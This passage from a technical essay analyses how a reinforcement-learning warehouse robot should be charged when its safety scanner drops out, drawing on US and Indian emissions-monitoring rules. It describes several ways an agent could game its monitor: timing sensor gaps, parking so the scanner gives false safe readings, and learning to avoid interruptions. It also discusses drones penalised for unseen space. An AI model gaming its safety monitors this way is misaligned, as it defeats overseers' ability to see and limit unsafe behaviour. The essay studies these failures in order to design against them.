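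In a repeat of the task, the monitor revealed rewards on only 5% of the steps when it was on. Monitored MBIE-EB still found the minimax-optimal policy, though much more slowly. Given a correct description of the monitor in advance, it needed 30% fewer steps on average. A designer who knows where a scanner loses reception could presumably shorten training by supplying that information in advance.

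The worst-case assumption is true in Bottleneck, where every hidden square has a cost of 10, so this is a favourable test of it. If the hidden squares were harmless, the same policy would take unnecessary detours, and this experiment doesn't measure how much reward those detours would lose.

The broader comparison covers 48 benchmark tasks from the Directed-E² paper. Monitored MBIE-EB did better than Directed-E² in 43 and about equally well in the other 5. But the theory behind Directed-E² assumes that the agent can observe every reward under some condition, and its benchmarks reflect that assumption. The 43 wins are therefore better evidence of efficient exploration than of the value of assuming the worst.

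### What changes with a neural network

Monitored MBIE-EB keeps a count for every combination of state and action, so it works only when a computer can list them all. Mohammedalamen and Bowling studied a simulated plant-watering robot whose task has more than 10¹⁸ states even on a 10 × 10 grid. A neural network can handle that many by treating similar states alike, but it then also predicts rewards it has never observed.

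The robot earned 1 for watering a dry plant, and lost 1 for overwatering and 0.2 for watering the floor. In one version, it could ask to see its reward, with a penalty of 0.2 per step. An agent that counted hidden rewards as zero kept asking at every step, because watering a plant counted for nothing unless it saw the reward. Counting a hidden safety cost as zero has the opposite effect, making unmonitored steps more attractive. An agent that learned a model of the reward and used its predictions in place of hidden rewards soon stopped asking and went on watering.

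In another version, the monitor worked only in the left half of the room. This problem is formally unsolvable, because nothing the agent sees rules out watering being harmful on the right. A minimax-optimal agent would assign every action there a cost of 1, the worst possible value, and would avoid that half and its plants. The neural network learned from the left half that watering dry plants is good, and did nearly as well on the right.

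The same ability did harm when the researchers placed cacti in the unmonitored half. The agent never saw the penalty of 1 for watering a cactus, and it watered the cacti about as often as the plants, even though the two looked different in its input.

To make the agent more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. Models trained on the same data tend to disagree about unfamiliar objects. At each update, the method drew ten of the models and improved the policy using the one or the five that predicted the lowest returns. The ordinary agent watered one kind of unfamiliar plant about four times per episode, though the number varied widely between runs. The cautious agents watered it about a fifth as often, and watered familiar plants 16% to 30% more.

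This is a compromise between trusting a guess and assuming the worst, and it keeps much more of the reward than assuming the worst does. But it gives no bound on true cost, because all 500 models learned from the same monitored area and could be wrong about the same plant. The bound from assuming the worst depends only on the numbers that the training program records, so it holds for a neural network as well as for a table. In a large problem, though, there is no assurance that the learner will find a good policy within the budget.

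### When a valid reading is false

All of these guarantees require truthful readings. If some valid readings understate the cost, the bound on true cost weakens to

E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d + E[total understatement on valid steps]

and the last term has no limit short of the length of the episode. Recall the episode in which people crowd round the robot for 100 steps and 30 of them are unsafe. If the scanner freezes during that time and keeps sending "4 metres" with fresh time stamps, the program accepts every reading and enters no charge. The record shows the 10 unsafe steps from the rest of the episode, and the true cost is 40.

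In *Reinforcement Learning With Imperfect Safety Constraints*, Ro, Lüttgen and Wolter (2022) study a safety monitor that reports some unsafe states as safe. They train a safety estimator to recognise these states and block actions that lead to them, which reduced violations by 37% on a simulated pendulum. They were still working on how to ensure that the estimator marks every unsafe state, even if it also marks some safe ones. The bound requires every unsafe state to be marked, and a 37% reduction in violations doesn't guarantee that.

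Penalizing missing readings also changes how much the agent gains from a false one. The table gives the points the agent loses on an unsafe step when u = 1.

| What the program receives on an unsafe step | Missing readings count as 0 | Missing readings count as violations |
|---|---|---|
| A true reading | λ | λ |
| No reading | 0 | λ |
| A false reading of a safe distance | 0 | 0 |

When missing readings carry no penalty, an agent gains as much from a missing reading as from a false one, and a missing reading is probably easier to cause. Once each missing reading carries a penalty of λ, only a false reading still helps. This is also true on safe steps, where a missing reading is still penalized by λ and any reading of a safe distance carries no penalty.

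The robot could mislead the program without forging any readings. Suppose it can park with its scanner facing a rack four metres away while people unload it from behind. The scanner accurately reports the current distance to the rack, which the program takes for the distance to the nearest person. If missing readings count as zero, this position is no better for the agent than one where people block the scanner. Under the charging rule it is much better, so training could replace a habit of blocked readings with a habit of false ones if the agent has such an action and comes across it. This is an inference from the payoffs, not an experimental finding.

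Falsified readings do occur where people run the instruments. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, the study of air monitoring in China, describes officials who sprayed water near sensors to lower the readings. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers and sometimes removed it when the readings became suspiciously low. In 2016 the central government tried to stop such practices by handing the stations to six private firms. It paid the running costs itself so that cities had no direct leverage over the firms.

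Cities could still buy other services from the firm that ran their stations. After the reform, a city's chance of signing such a contract in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to its chance of signing with the other firms, from a base of 12.5%. The increase came mainly from cities whose party secretary was 57 or younger, and so still eligible for promotion. Once a contract was in place, reported pollution fell by 3.3% to 5%, depending on the measure (a correction to the 6% given earlier), but the satellite estimates did not change significantly.

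The false readings also reduced enforcement. After the contracts, the quarterly chance that a factory within 15 kilometres of a station received an air-pollution penalty fell by 2.2 percentage points relative to factories 30 to 45 kilometres away. The average chance beforehand was 2.9%. A learner with a Lagrange multiplier would respond similarly, because false safe readings lower λ.

The study infers the manipulation from the gap between station readings and satellite estimates, which are less precise. Cities chose when to sign contracts, so the study can't rule out every other explanation. It also didn't examine penalties for missing data, so it isn't evidence that such penalties lead people to falsify readings. The researchers could detect the discrepancy because satellites measured the same air and cities couldn't tamper with them by spraying water.

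## How large should the charge be?

A fault charge of u = 1 guarantees that the recorded cost is never below the true cost, but it uses up part of the budget on faults that hid nothing unsafe. A smaller charge uses less of the budget but penalizes the agent less for hiding unsafe behavior. The lowest workable charge depends on what the agent could hide, and the highest depends on how often the sensors fail on their own.

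### Two pressures on u

Let m be the average cost per step that a working scanner would record in a particular place. For each step there, the agent loses λm if the scanner works and λu if it is blocked. By hiding a step, the agent therefore gains

λ(m − u)

This is positive whenever u is below m. A higher λ makes the gain or loss larger but doesn't change its sign. To deter hiding everywhere, the designer needs

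u ≥ m in the worst place where the agent could hide

Hiding may also reduce the number of deliveries the robot makes. If each hidden step lowers the reward by g, the robot benefits from hiding only when λ(m − u) is greater than g, so a charge slightly below m might be enough to deter it. But λ changes during training. With m = 0.5, u = 0.3 and g = 0.1, the robot benefits from hiding once λ rises above 0.5.

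The value of m also depends on how precisely the agent can time a fault. In the earlier unloading example, 30 of 100 steps were unsafe, so m was 0.3 for the whole stretch. A charge of 0.3 would therefore remove any gain from blocking the scanner throughout. If the robot could block the scanner on only the 30 unsafe steps, m would be 1 for those steps, and u would have to be at least 1 to deter it.

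If the charge u is at least the average true cost of the missing steps, the bound on average true cost still holds, regardless of why the steps are missing. But the bound does not hold within each episode, because any one missing step may have a true cost of 1.

The argument for a smaller charge is that it uses less of the budget on innocent faults, which the agent did nothing to cause. At rate p, these faults use up p × u × 1,000 of the budget per episode. The table shows the effect for p = 1%, or ten such faults per episode.

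| Fault charge u | Budget used by innocent faults | Budget left for other steps | Gain from hiding a step where m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | −0.5λ |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 22 | +0.2λ |

At u = 0.3, the robot could take about 73 hidden steps in a place where m is 0.5 before using up the remaining 22 in its budget. About 37 of those steps would be unsafe, so the true cost would be nearly 50% over the budget, while the recorded cost would be exactly 25.

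If the designer will give up at most s of the budget to innocent faults, the charge has to satisfy

m ≤ u ≤ s / (1,000p)

With s = 5 and p = 1%, the upper limit is 0.5, which is just enough where m is 0.5. If the fault rate doubles to 2%, the upper limit falls to 0.25, so no charge satisfies both conditions. The designer then has to fit a more reliable scanner, close off the hiding place, or give up more of the budget.

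### Charges based on past readings

A flat worst-case charge needs no data, and the agent can't lower it by its behaviour. Its disadvantage is that a sensor dropout in an empty aisle gets the same charge as one in a crowd.

A designer could instead charge a high percentile of recent readings, such as the 95th, which is the value that 95% of readings do not exceed. This suits a quantity that varies continuously, such as the force of a collision, but it fails for a cost that is either 0 or 1. A robot with at most 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 has a cost of 0 on more than 95% of its steps, so the 95th percentile is 0 and missing readings again add no cost. The designer could avoid this by counting unsafe steps in blocks of 100 and taking a percentile of the block totals.

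The agent can also lower a percentile by hiding its worst readings. If 30% of the steps in some period are dangerous and the agent hides the readings from exactly those steps, every remaining reading is safe, so any percentile of them is also safe.

Another option is to estimate the cost of a hidden step from the recorded conditions and add a margin for uncertainty. In the simplest case, the robot has n valid readings from an aisle and none shows a violation. If the readings are independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the aisle's violation rate is

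1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 1 − e^(−3/n)

This has the same form as the formula Kazemipour and colleagues use to decide how long to keep looking for a hidden reward. Used as a fault charge, it would fall from 0.95 after one reading to 0.03 after a hundred, so a dropout would be charged much less in a familiar aisle than in an unfamiliar one. But consecutive steps are not independent, so a hundred readings from one quiet minute hold much less information than the formula assumes. Counting visits to the aisle instead of steps would be safer.

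The margin accounts for chance, but not for readings that are missing not at random. Suppose the scanner fails only when someone covers it, and the true cost of those steps is 1. After ten thousand valid readings without a violation, the charge for those steps would be only 0.0003. A neural network trained only on valid readings would have the same weakness. This kind of charge is therefore reasonable for faults that are unrelated to danger and that the agent can't cause, but it deters the agent from hiding danger only where the valid readings already include that danger.

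### A charge that rises with the gaps

US air pollution law gives a detailed example of a charge that depends on how long and how often readings are missing. Most fossil-fuel power plants must continuously measure the pollution in their chimneys and report hourly figures. Regulators use these figures in cap-and-trade programmes, where a plant needs permits for what it emits, so a higher figure costs the plant money. The EPA ignores missing days at the outdoor monitors described earlier, but a power plant must enter a number for every hour in which it burns fuel and has no reading.

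The rules are in Part 75 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, cited here from the eCFR, a continuously updated online version that is not an official legal edition. For sulphur dioxide (SO₂), *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* bases the substitute value on the length of the gap and on availability, the share of the last 8,760 operating hours (a full year of running) with a valid reading. The last column below shows the result for an invented plant that normally emits 100 parts per million (ppm).

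| Availability | Length of gap | Value entered for each missing hour | Example (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hour before and the hour after | 100 |
| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if that is higher | 140 |
| 90% to under 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hour before and the hour after | 100 |
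| 90% to under 95% | Over 8 hours | 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if that is higher | 160 |
| 80% to under 90% | Any | Highest of the last 720 valid hours | 250 |
| Under 80% | Any | Maximum potential concentration | 800 |

The maximum potential concentration is an upper limit that the plant calculates in advance, for example from the sulphur content of its fuel. It corresponds to cₘₐₓ, so a plant in the lowest band faces the same worst-case charge as a robot with u = 1. A plant in the top band fills a short gap using a version of the averaging rule.

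Every hour in a gap gets the same value, which depends on the gap's length. At 95% availability or more, the invented plant enters a total of 24 × 100 = 2,400 for a 24-hour gap and 25 × 140 = 3,500 for a 25-hour gap. The twenty-fifth hour therefore adds 1,100, eleven times as much as an ordinary hour.

Availability changes more slowly. A monitor with a perfect record can miss 438 hours before it leaves the top band, 876 before it falls below 90% and 1,752 before it falls below 80%. The plant recalculates availability every hour, even during a gap, so one very long outage can take a monitor through all four bands. Each missing hour lowers availability until the plant has run for another 8,760 hours.

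For nitrogen oxides, Part 75 also takes account of how hard the plant was running. In the two upper bands, a plant that generates power fills a short gap with the average reading from 2,160 earlier hours in the same load range. This is like estimating a robot's hidden cost from its aisle and speed. Below 80% availability, the plant must enter the maximum regardless of load.

### Evidence from other instruments

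Some plants have a scrubber, which removes SO₂ from the gas before it reaches the chimney. If the scrubber fails during a gap in the readings, emissions jump, and an average of the hours before and after would be far too low. eCFR's *Missing Data Substitution Procedures* therefore lets such plants use the table only for hours when their records show that the scrubber was working properly. The plant must define in advance which operating measurements show this. Without those records, it must enter the maximum potential concentration, even if the gap lasts one hour and is the only one that year. If it has a certified monitor on the gas entering the scrubber, it may enter that monitor's reading instead.

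A plant with good scrubber records may also enter lower values when availability is below 90%. Between 80% and 90%, it may enter the highest recent concentration measured while the scrubber was working, rather than the highest recent concentration overall. Below 80%, it may replace the maximum potential concentration with either the maximum expected concentration or 1.25 times the highest recent value measured with the scrubber working, whichever is higher.

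The same approach would suit the warehouse robot. Suppose a switch on a gate records whether aisle 7 is closed to people. The designer could charge nothing for a dropout while the gate is shut and 1 for any other dropout. As long as the agent can't operate the gate or the switch, this meets the deterrence condition, because m is close to zero in a closed aisle.

Part 75 gives plants two other ways to avoid the table. Readings from a certified backup monitor count as real data, both for the missing hours and for availability. A plant with a scrubber can ask the EPA to approve a method that calculates its emissions from other measurements, but may use it only while availability is at least 90%. This limit would make sense for a robot's learned cost model too, since the designer can check its predictions only on steps with valid readings.

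### How often plants use the substitutes

The EPA (2021) analysed reports from 3,963 generating units for 2015 to 2019. The reports covered 181,189,654 operating hours across all the measured quantities, and plants entered substitute values for 0.6% of those hours. The rate ranged from 0.2% for oxygen to 1.1% for the flow of gas up the chimney, and was 0.9% for SO₂.

The agency sorted the substitutes by how likely they were to overstate emissions. The likelihood was low for 388,837 hours, moderate for 246,793 and high for 468,781. The last group, the most conservative, made up 42% of all substituted hours. Most gaps may still have been short, because a single outage of 500 hours adds as many hours as a hundred outages of five hours.

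The EPA says plants have an incentive to keep missing data to a minimum because they don't want to report more pollution than they emit. The low rate of missing data fits that explanation, but the figures don't include similar plants under a flat charge or no charge. Plants might have kept their monitors running anyway, and the instruments may be reliable.

*Lessons learned about monitor performance from Acid Rain Program emissions data* (1997) covers 5.32 million hourly records from the second quarter of 1996, early in the US permit market for SO₂. Plants entered substitute values less than 3% of the time, and average monitor availability was 96%. The EPA first issued the substitution rules in 1993, so these plants already faced charges for missing data. These older figures therefore don't settle whether the charges caused the improvement, which better equipment or more experienced staff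 could also explain.

### What a strategic operator could still do

The lenient treatment of short gaps fails the deterrence condition. Suppose the invented plant, which has no scrubber, burns high-sulphur coal for 20 hours, raising its emissions from 100 to 600 ppm. If its monitor is off for exactly those hours and monitor availability is at least 95%, the plant enters 100 ppm for each hour. In the notation used for the robot, u is 100 and m is 600.

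Because of the 95% band, the plant could hide at most 438 hours out of 8,760. If it emitted 600 ppm in each of those hours and 100 ppm in the rest, its recorded emissions would be 20% below its true emissions. A plant with a scrubber couldn't do the same by switching the scrubber off, because it would have no records showing that the scrubber was working properly in those hours and would have to enter the maximum.

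Plants can also exploit the edges between the bands. As the rule is worded, a single valid hour ends a gap, so a plant that expects a 49-hour outage would do better with two 24-hour gaps and one valid hour between them. A plant with 95.1% availability has a strong reason to avoid more missing hours, while one with 99.9% can lose several hundred and still be charged the lowest rate. The percentiles and the recent maximum come only from valid hours, so a plant that hides its dirtiest hours also lowers the charge for its later gaps.

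Plants don't appear to use this slack on a large scale. If every plant hid as many hours as the top band allows, about 5% of hours would be missing, but only 0.6% are. The EPA says that a significant majority of monitors provide valid data for more than 99% of operating hours. But 1% of a year of continuous operation is about 88 hours, so the totals don't rule out a few well-timed gaps.

No published study seems to have tested whether power plants time their gaps in this way. The EPA's public records would allow one, because they include a code for how the plant measured or calculated each hourly value. A researcher could check whether unusually many gaps end just before the 8-hour and 24-hour limits, or whether availability figures cluster just above 90% and 95%. Honest engineers could also produce both patterns by hurrying to finish repairs before the charge goes up. Evidence that plants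 hide emissions would require an independent estimate of emissions during the gaps, as Mu and colleagues had for outdoor air.

### A randomised trial in Surat

The closest thing to an experiment on a rising charge is a trial with 318 large coal-burning plants in Surat, India, reported in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025). The state regulator required all the plants to install continuous monitors for particle pollution and randomly assigned 162 of them to a new permit market. The other 156 stayed under the existing rules, which did not allow officials to penalise a plant based on its monitor readings.

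Plants in the market had to fill in missing data at a rate that depended on how much of the week they had reported. The study's online appendix, by Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2024), gives the rates:

| Share of the week with data | Value entered for missing data |
|---|---|
| Over 95% | The plant's own average for that week |
| 80–95% | Its 75th percentile for that week |
| 50–80% | Its 90th percentile for that week |
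| 1–50% | Its 90th percentile over the three months before the current compliance period |
| Under 1% | A flat 8.08 kilograms per hour |

Before the trial, plants in the market group emitted an average of 3.62 kilograms per hour, so the flat rate was more than twice the normal level.

Market plants reported data at higher rates than the others throughout the trial, although the gap had largely closed by the end. Greenstone and colleagues attribute the difference to the replacement rule, because a market plant that didn't report had to buy more permits. This is better evidence than the EPA's figures because the trial assigned plants to the market at random. But market plants also faced a cap, permit trading and automatic fines, and the trial can't separate the effects of these from the effect of the charge. No plants faced a flat charge, so the trial also doesn't show that a rising charge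 works better.

The trial does show how large such a charge can get when gaps are common. The appendix compares emissions under the market's rule with an estimate that fills gaps with each plant's own average. The market's rule made the market plants' emissions look about a third higher than that estimate, and it would have added about 86% for the control plants, which had more missing data. US power plants are missing under 1% of hours, so a severe top rate is much easier for them to bear.

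The Surat schedule also has weak points. In the 80–95% and 50–80% bands, it calculates the percentile from only the readings that remain in that week. A plant that hid the dirtiest 40% of its week would pay for the 90th percentile of the cleaner 60%. A plant could also avoid the flat rate with less than two hours of data per week.

The rule also erred in the other direction by charging some plants that were emitting nothing. When the market reopened after the COVID-19 lockdown, many plants were still closed, but the rule substituted high values for their missing readings. Greenstone and colleagues report that 37 plants would have broken the rules in that period without extra permits from the regulator. Part 75 avoids this problem by requiring substitutes only while a unit is burning fuel. Similarly, a robot's training program shouldn't charge for missing readings while the robot is switched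 off.

### A rising charge for the robot

Suppose radio noise interrupts the scanner for a step or two at a time, while a robot that parks against an obstacle blocks its scanner for dozens of steps. The designer could charge 0.1 per step for gaps of up to three steps and 1 per step for longer ones. To limit repeated short gaps, the low rate might apply only to the first K = 5 short-gap steps in an episode, with the rest charged at 1. Ten one-step dropouts would then use 5.5 of the budget instead of 10, and a 100-step blockage would still use 100.

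Each step at the low rate can understate the true cost by up to 0.9, so the bound becomes

E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d + K(1 − 0.1) = 25 + 4.5 = 29.5

The designer could restore the original guarantee by lowering the budget to 20.5. But after ten isolated dropouts, that leaves 20.5 − 5.5 = 15 for unsafe steps, the same as under the flat charge. The low rate saves budget only if the designer accepts that the true cost might exceed 25. Accepting this may be reasonable if an engineer can show that the robot cannot control when short gaps occur. If the robot can turn its scanner away for three steps and back for one, the designer can no longer use the length of a gap to tell accidental gaps from deliberate ones.

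A rising charge also makes learning harder. In a CMDP, the cost of a step depends on the current state and action, but this charge also depends on how long the gap has lasted and how many low-charge steps the agent has used. The agent needs to observe both counts, because otherwise two steps that look identical to it could have very different costs.

The program must also correct the earlier charges once a short gap becomes a long one. The simplest way is to charge 0.1 for each of the first three steps and add the remaining 2.7 at the fourth, which brings that step's total charge to 3.7. The agent then has a much stronger incentive to restore the reading just before the fourth step than at any other time, as the power plant does just before its twenty-fifth hour.

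## Will the agent avoid places that strain its sensors?

Counting missing readings as safety violations gives the agent a reason to keep its sensors working, and often the easiest way to do that is to avoid places where they tend to fail. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on what is in those places, which a count of missing readings doesn't measure.

### The price of a dusty aisle

Let p be the chance that the scanner drops out on a given step, and v the chance that a valid reading there shows a violation. The expected penalty for the step is

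λ[(1 − p)v + pu]

The part of the penalty that comes from faults, λup, depends on how well the scanner works, not on whether anyone is nearby. In an empty aisle, v is zero, so λup is the whole penalty.

Suppose forklifts raise dust in aisle 9, and the scanner loses 3% of its readings there. The aisle is 200 steps long, so one trip brings 200 × 0.03 = 6 charges on average. The aisle is also a shortcut that saves time worth 2 points of reward. At λ = 0.5 and u = 1, the charges subtract 3 points, so the agent learns to go around. Lowering u to 0.5 reduces the penalty to 1.5 points, and the agent learns to take the shortcut.

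With u = 1, the agent breaks even at λ = 1/3, and where λ settles depends on the violations from the rest of the episode. If the robot's other steps add up to 15 violations per episode, one trip through the dust brings the total to 21, which is within the budget of 25, so λ falls and the robot takes the shortcut. If they add up to 22, the trip brings the total to 28 and λ rises. Once λ passes 1/3, the robot avoids the aisle, the total drops back to 22, and λ falls again. If nothing else changes, the best policy within the budget uses the aisle in half of the episodes, for an average of exactly 25 violations. How often the robot enters the dust therefore depends partly on how many people it meets elsewhere.

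The agent can sometimes do better by slowing down than by staying away. If driving at half speed raised so little dust that the dropout rate fell to 0.5%, the trip would take 400 steps and bring only 2 charges. At λ = 0.5, those charges would subtract 1 point from the shortcut's 2, leaving 1 to make up for the lost time. The designer presumably hoped for this kind of response, but the agent can learn it only if it happens to try driving slowly there.

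### Avoidance that is right, wasteful or harmful

Sometimes the robot should avoid aisle 9. If people work there and the dust hides them, some of the six missing readings coincide with real violations. Suppose a fraction h of them do, and all the visible steps are safe. If the cost counted only real violations, the trip's cost would be 6h, and at λ = 0.5 the robot would still avoid the shortcut whenever h was above two thirds.

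If nobody ever enters the aisle, h is zero, and the robot loses 2 points per trip by taking a detour that prevents nothing.

Avoidance can also make the robot more dangerous. Suppose someone steps out in front of it, and the only clear space is a patch of thick dust where the scanner drops out on 30% of steps. Swerving takes 10 steps and incurs 3 expected charges. Staying on course puts the robot within two metres of the person for 2 steps, which costs 2. The robot prefers to stay on course at any λ above zero, because λ multiplies both numbers. Its true cost is then 2 instead of 0. The worst-case bound still holds because it limits the total cost, but it doesn't determine which of two actions is safer. A charge of 0.5 would reduce the cost of swerving to 1.5 and reverse the choice.

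The penalty might teach a robot to brake whenever dust rises, if standing still lets the air clear. Stopping is often harmless in a warehouse, but it isn't a general solution. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs with Incomplete and Noisy Observations* (2019) points out that stopping when data go missing could be fatal for a self-driving car at high speed.

A trip down aisle 9 counts as six violations whether people are hidden in the dust or the aisle is empty, so the designer again needs outside information, such as a second camera above the dust.

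### Planners that steer around bad sensing

No published experiment seems to have measured this kind of avoidance in a learner with a safety budget. But researchers have built many robots that deliberately avoid places where they perceive badly, and these give some idea of what a robot gives up by avoiding them and when doing so helps.

The simplest method adds a term for sensing conditions to a path's score. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier planners that score a path by a weighted sum of its length and the density of visual features along it. They include feature density because a camera-guided robot loses track of its position where there is little to see. A baseline in *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) penalizes a planner for crossing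 unknown space, to help the robot avoid hidden obstacles. Other planners use a hard rule. One in *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) checks for nearby regions where the vehicle's perception model is unreliable. If no safe path is left, the vehicle backs up slightly and turns away.

Rabiee and colleagues' own system is more selective. It represents a building as a network of locations, where each connection has a travel time and a probability that the robot gets through. The planner minimises the expected total time, including the time to recover from failures. To estimate the probabilities, a neural network marks the patches of the robot's camera images where the robot's depth estimate is probably wrong. A second model then predicts whether those errors will cause a failure, such as a collision or the robot getting stuck behind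 an obstacle that isn't there.

The researchers compared their method with a planner that counts past failures on each connection and learns to avoid the bad ones. They tested both in places the robot had not seen before.

| Test | Tasks | Completed with predicted failures | Completed with counted failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot, maze | 11 | 100% | 73% |
| Real robot, whole floor of a building | 20 | 100% | 80% |
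| Simulated town | 100 | 97% | 83% |

The real-robot samples are small (73% is 8 of 11 tasks). The simulation results are in the same direction, though, and avoidance added almost no time there. The predictive planner took as long on average as a planner that knew the true failure probabilities in advance, on tasks that both completed.

Part of the reason may be that this system avoids expected failures rather than perception errors. A wrong depth estimate for a wall that the robot will never approach does not affect the route. A rule that counts bad readings as safety violations would count every error, whether or not it could lead to a failure. These results are therefore evidence that an agent will avoid places where bad sensing leads to harm, but only weak evidence that it will avoid bad sensing in general.

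### A drone that counts the unseen as solid

In *Reinforcement Learning for Active Perception in Autonomous Navigation*, Malczyk, Kulkarni and Alexis (2026) come closer to the charging rule, because their agent learns from a penalty that counts missing information as danger. They trained a small drone to fly through cluttered corridors. The simulator divides space into 10-centimetre cubes and marks each as free, occupied or unknown. At every step the drone loses reward for each occupied or unknown cube within 40 centimetres, so a cube that no sensor has seen counts as much as a wall. The penalty has a fixed weight, with no budget or λ.

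They also tested a stricter rule that lets the drone move only in directions its camera can currently see. The table gives the results in simulated corridors with 30 obstacles, for policies without a map of the drone's surroundings. A flight timed out if the drone had neither reached the goal nor crashed after 10 seconds.

| Camera | May fly where it can't see | Reached the goal | Timed out | Crashed |
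|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Yes | 65.3% | 2.3% | 32.4% |
| Fixed | No | 71.5% | 8.9% | 19.6% |
| Movable | Yes | 83.2% | 0.5% | 16.3% |
| Movable | No | 94.9% | 2.4% | 2.7% |

With a fixed camera, the rule prevented many crashes but almost quadrupled the timeouts. (With 10 or 20 obstacles it reduced timeouts as well, so the increase appeared only in the densest corridors.) With a movable camera, the rule prevented slightly more crashes and added only about two percentage points of timeouts. A drone that can turn its camera can look into unseen space before entering it, so it doesn't have to stay out.

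The difference also appeared in a real T-shaped corridor. The fixed-camera drone under the strict rule got stuck at narrow places and could not reach its target. After the researchers removed two panels, it got through but hit something on the way. A drone with a movable camera, a local map and an extra reward for seeing new space scanned the side branch before turning and reached its target with the panels in place.

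That extra reward raised the share of the simulated corridor that the drone observed from 43.4% to 63.4% but didn't make flights safer. Crashes went from 2.6% to 2.9%. All nine versions in the comparison kept the penalty for unknown cubes, so we can't tell from the study how much avoidance the penalty itself caused.

*Massive Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning for Active SLAM* (2026) does something similar for a robot that maps a place while working out its own position. Its reward function penalizes high uncertainty about that position and rewards reducing it. The resulting policy explores boldly when uncertainty is low and switches to actions that reduce uncertainty when its estimates get worse. This suggests giving the warehouse robot some way to recover a reading, such as a scanner wiper or a slower gear, before penalizing it for losing one. Otherwise, avoidance may be the only response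 it can learn.

### Agents that learn to avoid interruption

A closely related problem arises when people sometimes have to stop a learning robot. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked how to keep an agent from learning to prevent or seek such interruptions. Their example is also a warehouse robot. It earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside is then worth about 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside. The designer wanted it to go outside, and nobody meant the shutdowns to discourage that.

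In the dusty aisle, as in the other case, an event in one place lowers that place's value, and the agent can't tell whether the event is part of its task.

Orseau and Armstrong solve their version of the problem by having the operator temporarily impose a different policy during an interruption, without changing the robot's observations or rewards. Whether this distorts learning depends on the algorithm. Q-learning, a standard method, values a situation by the best action available in it, even if the operator forced another one, so it still learns what would be best to do without interruptions. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action the robot actually took. Forced actions then lower the value of every situation in which interruptions are common, and the robot learns to avoid them. A small change to Sarsa removes this effect.

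The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, so the operator can't interrupt it every time from the start. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly can also be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test problems, lists policy-gradient methods, which include PPO, among those that are not safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes helps.

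Even with Q-learning, this solution wouldn't help the robot in the dust. A fault charge changes the cost the robot receives rather than its actions, and Q-learning learns from that cost as it would from any other. Orseau and Armstrong also want an agent that is indifferent to interruptions, whereas a designer who charges for dropouts wants the agent to avoid causing them. The agent should be indifferent only to dropouts that would have happened anyway.

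An older proposal, which Orseau and Armstrong credit to Armstrong in 2015, fits better. It gives the agent "compensatory rewards" that cancel the bias from an interruption. For sensor faults, these rewards would offset the penalties the agent normally receives for faults in a given place.

### Subtracting the natural fault rate

Let b be the natural fault rate of a place, meaning the share of steps on which the scanner drops out there when the robot is doing nothing to cause it. The program charges u for each fault as before, and subtracts ub on every step, with or without a fault. The expected fault charge per step is then

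u(p − b)

In aisle 9, b is 3%. A robot that drives normally has p = b, so its charges average zero and it takes the shortcut. If it drives so fast that the dropout rate p rises to 6%, the excess is 3% of 200 steps, or 6 charges. At λ = 0.5, these subtract 3 points, which discourages the robot from speeding through the dust but not from using the aisle.

The subtraction has to apply on steps with valid readings too. If the program only counted each fault as 0.97 violations instead of 1, the trip would still add 5.8 violations, and almost nothing would change. But subtracting on every step means that each valid step in the aisle slightly lowers the robot's violation count. If the dust settles at night and the true fault rate drops to 1%, the count falls by an average of 0.02 per step in the aisle. After five hundred steps it would be 10 lower, which would let the robot commit 10 more violations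 near people somewhere else.

The baseline must also come from data the agent can't influence. If the program estimated b from the robot's own training runs, a robot that kept blocking its scanner in some corner would raise the baseline there until the charge disappeared. An engineer could instead drive the robot through each aisle before training. With 1,000 independent readings, the standard error of a 3% rate is about half a percentage point, or roughly one charge per trip down aisle 9. Real dropouts come in clusters, so the uncertainty would be larger. Rabiee and colleagues describe a similar problem with planners that count failures by location, which need many visits to each place and learn nothing that transfers to a new building.

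A more serious drawback is the loss of the worst-case bound. Charged cost without the subtraction is never below true cost, so with u = 1 the most a designer can now prove is

E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d + E[Σ bₜ]

where bₜ is the natural rate at the robot's location on step t. One trip through aisle 9 raises the limit from 25 to 31, and a robot that spends the whole episode there raises it to 55. Tightening the budget in advance can't fully repair this, because covering the worst case would mean taking 30 from a budget of 25.

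Subtracting the natural fault rate also doesn't separate justified avoidance from needless avoidance. The robot will now enter the dust whether or not people are working there, so instead of avoiding the area when it is empty, it may enter when it is occupied. If the scanner drops out in some spot mainly because people crowd around the robot, the natural rate there is high because of the same danger the penalty is meant to prevent. A designer should therefore subtract only faults with a known, harmless cause, and needs some evidence that nobody is near when they occur.

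### Training the robot to work without the sensor

Another approach is to accept the dropouts and train a policy that works despite them. Skand, Pandit and colleagues (2025) did this in *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies* by hiding randomly chosen sensors from the policy during training. For simple sensors such as joint encoders, they also gave the policy a list of which ones were present, so it could distinguish a lost reading from a reading of zero.

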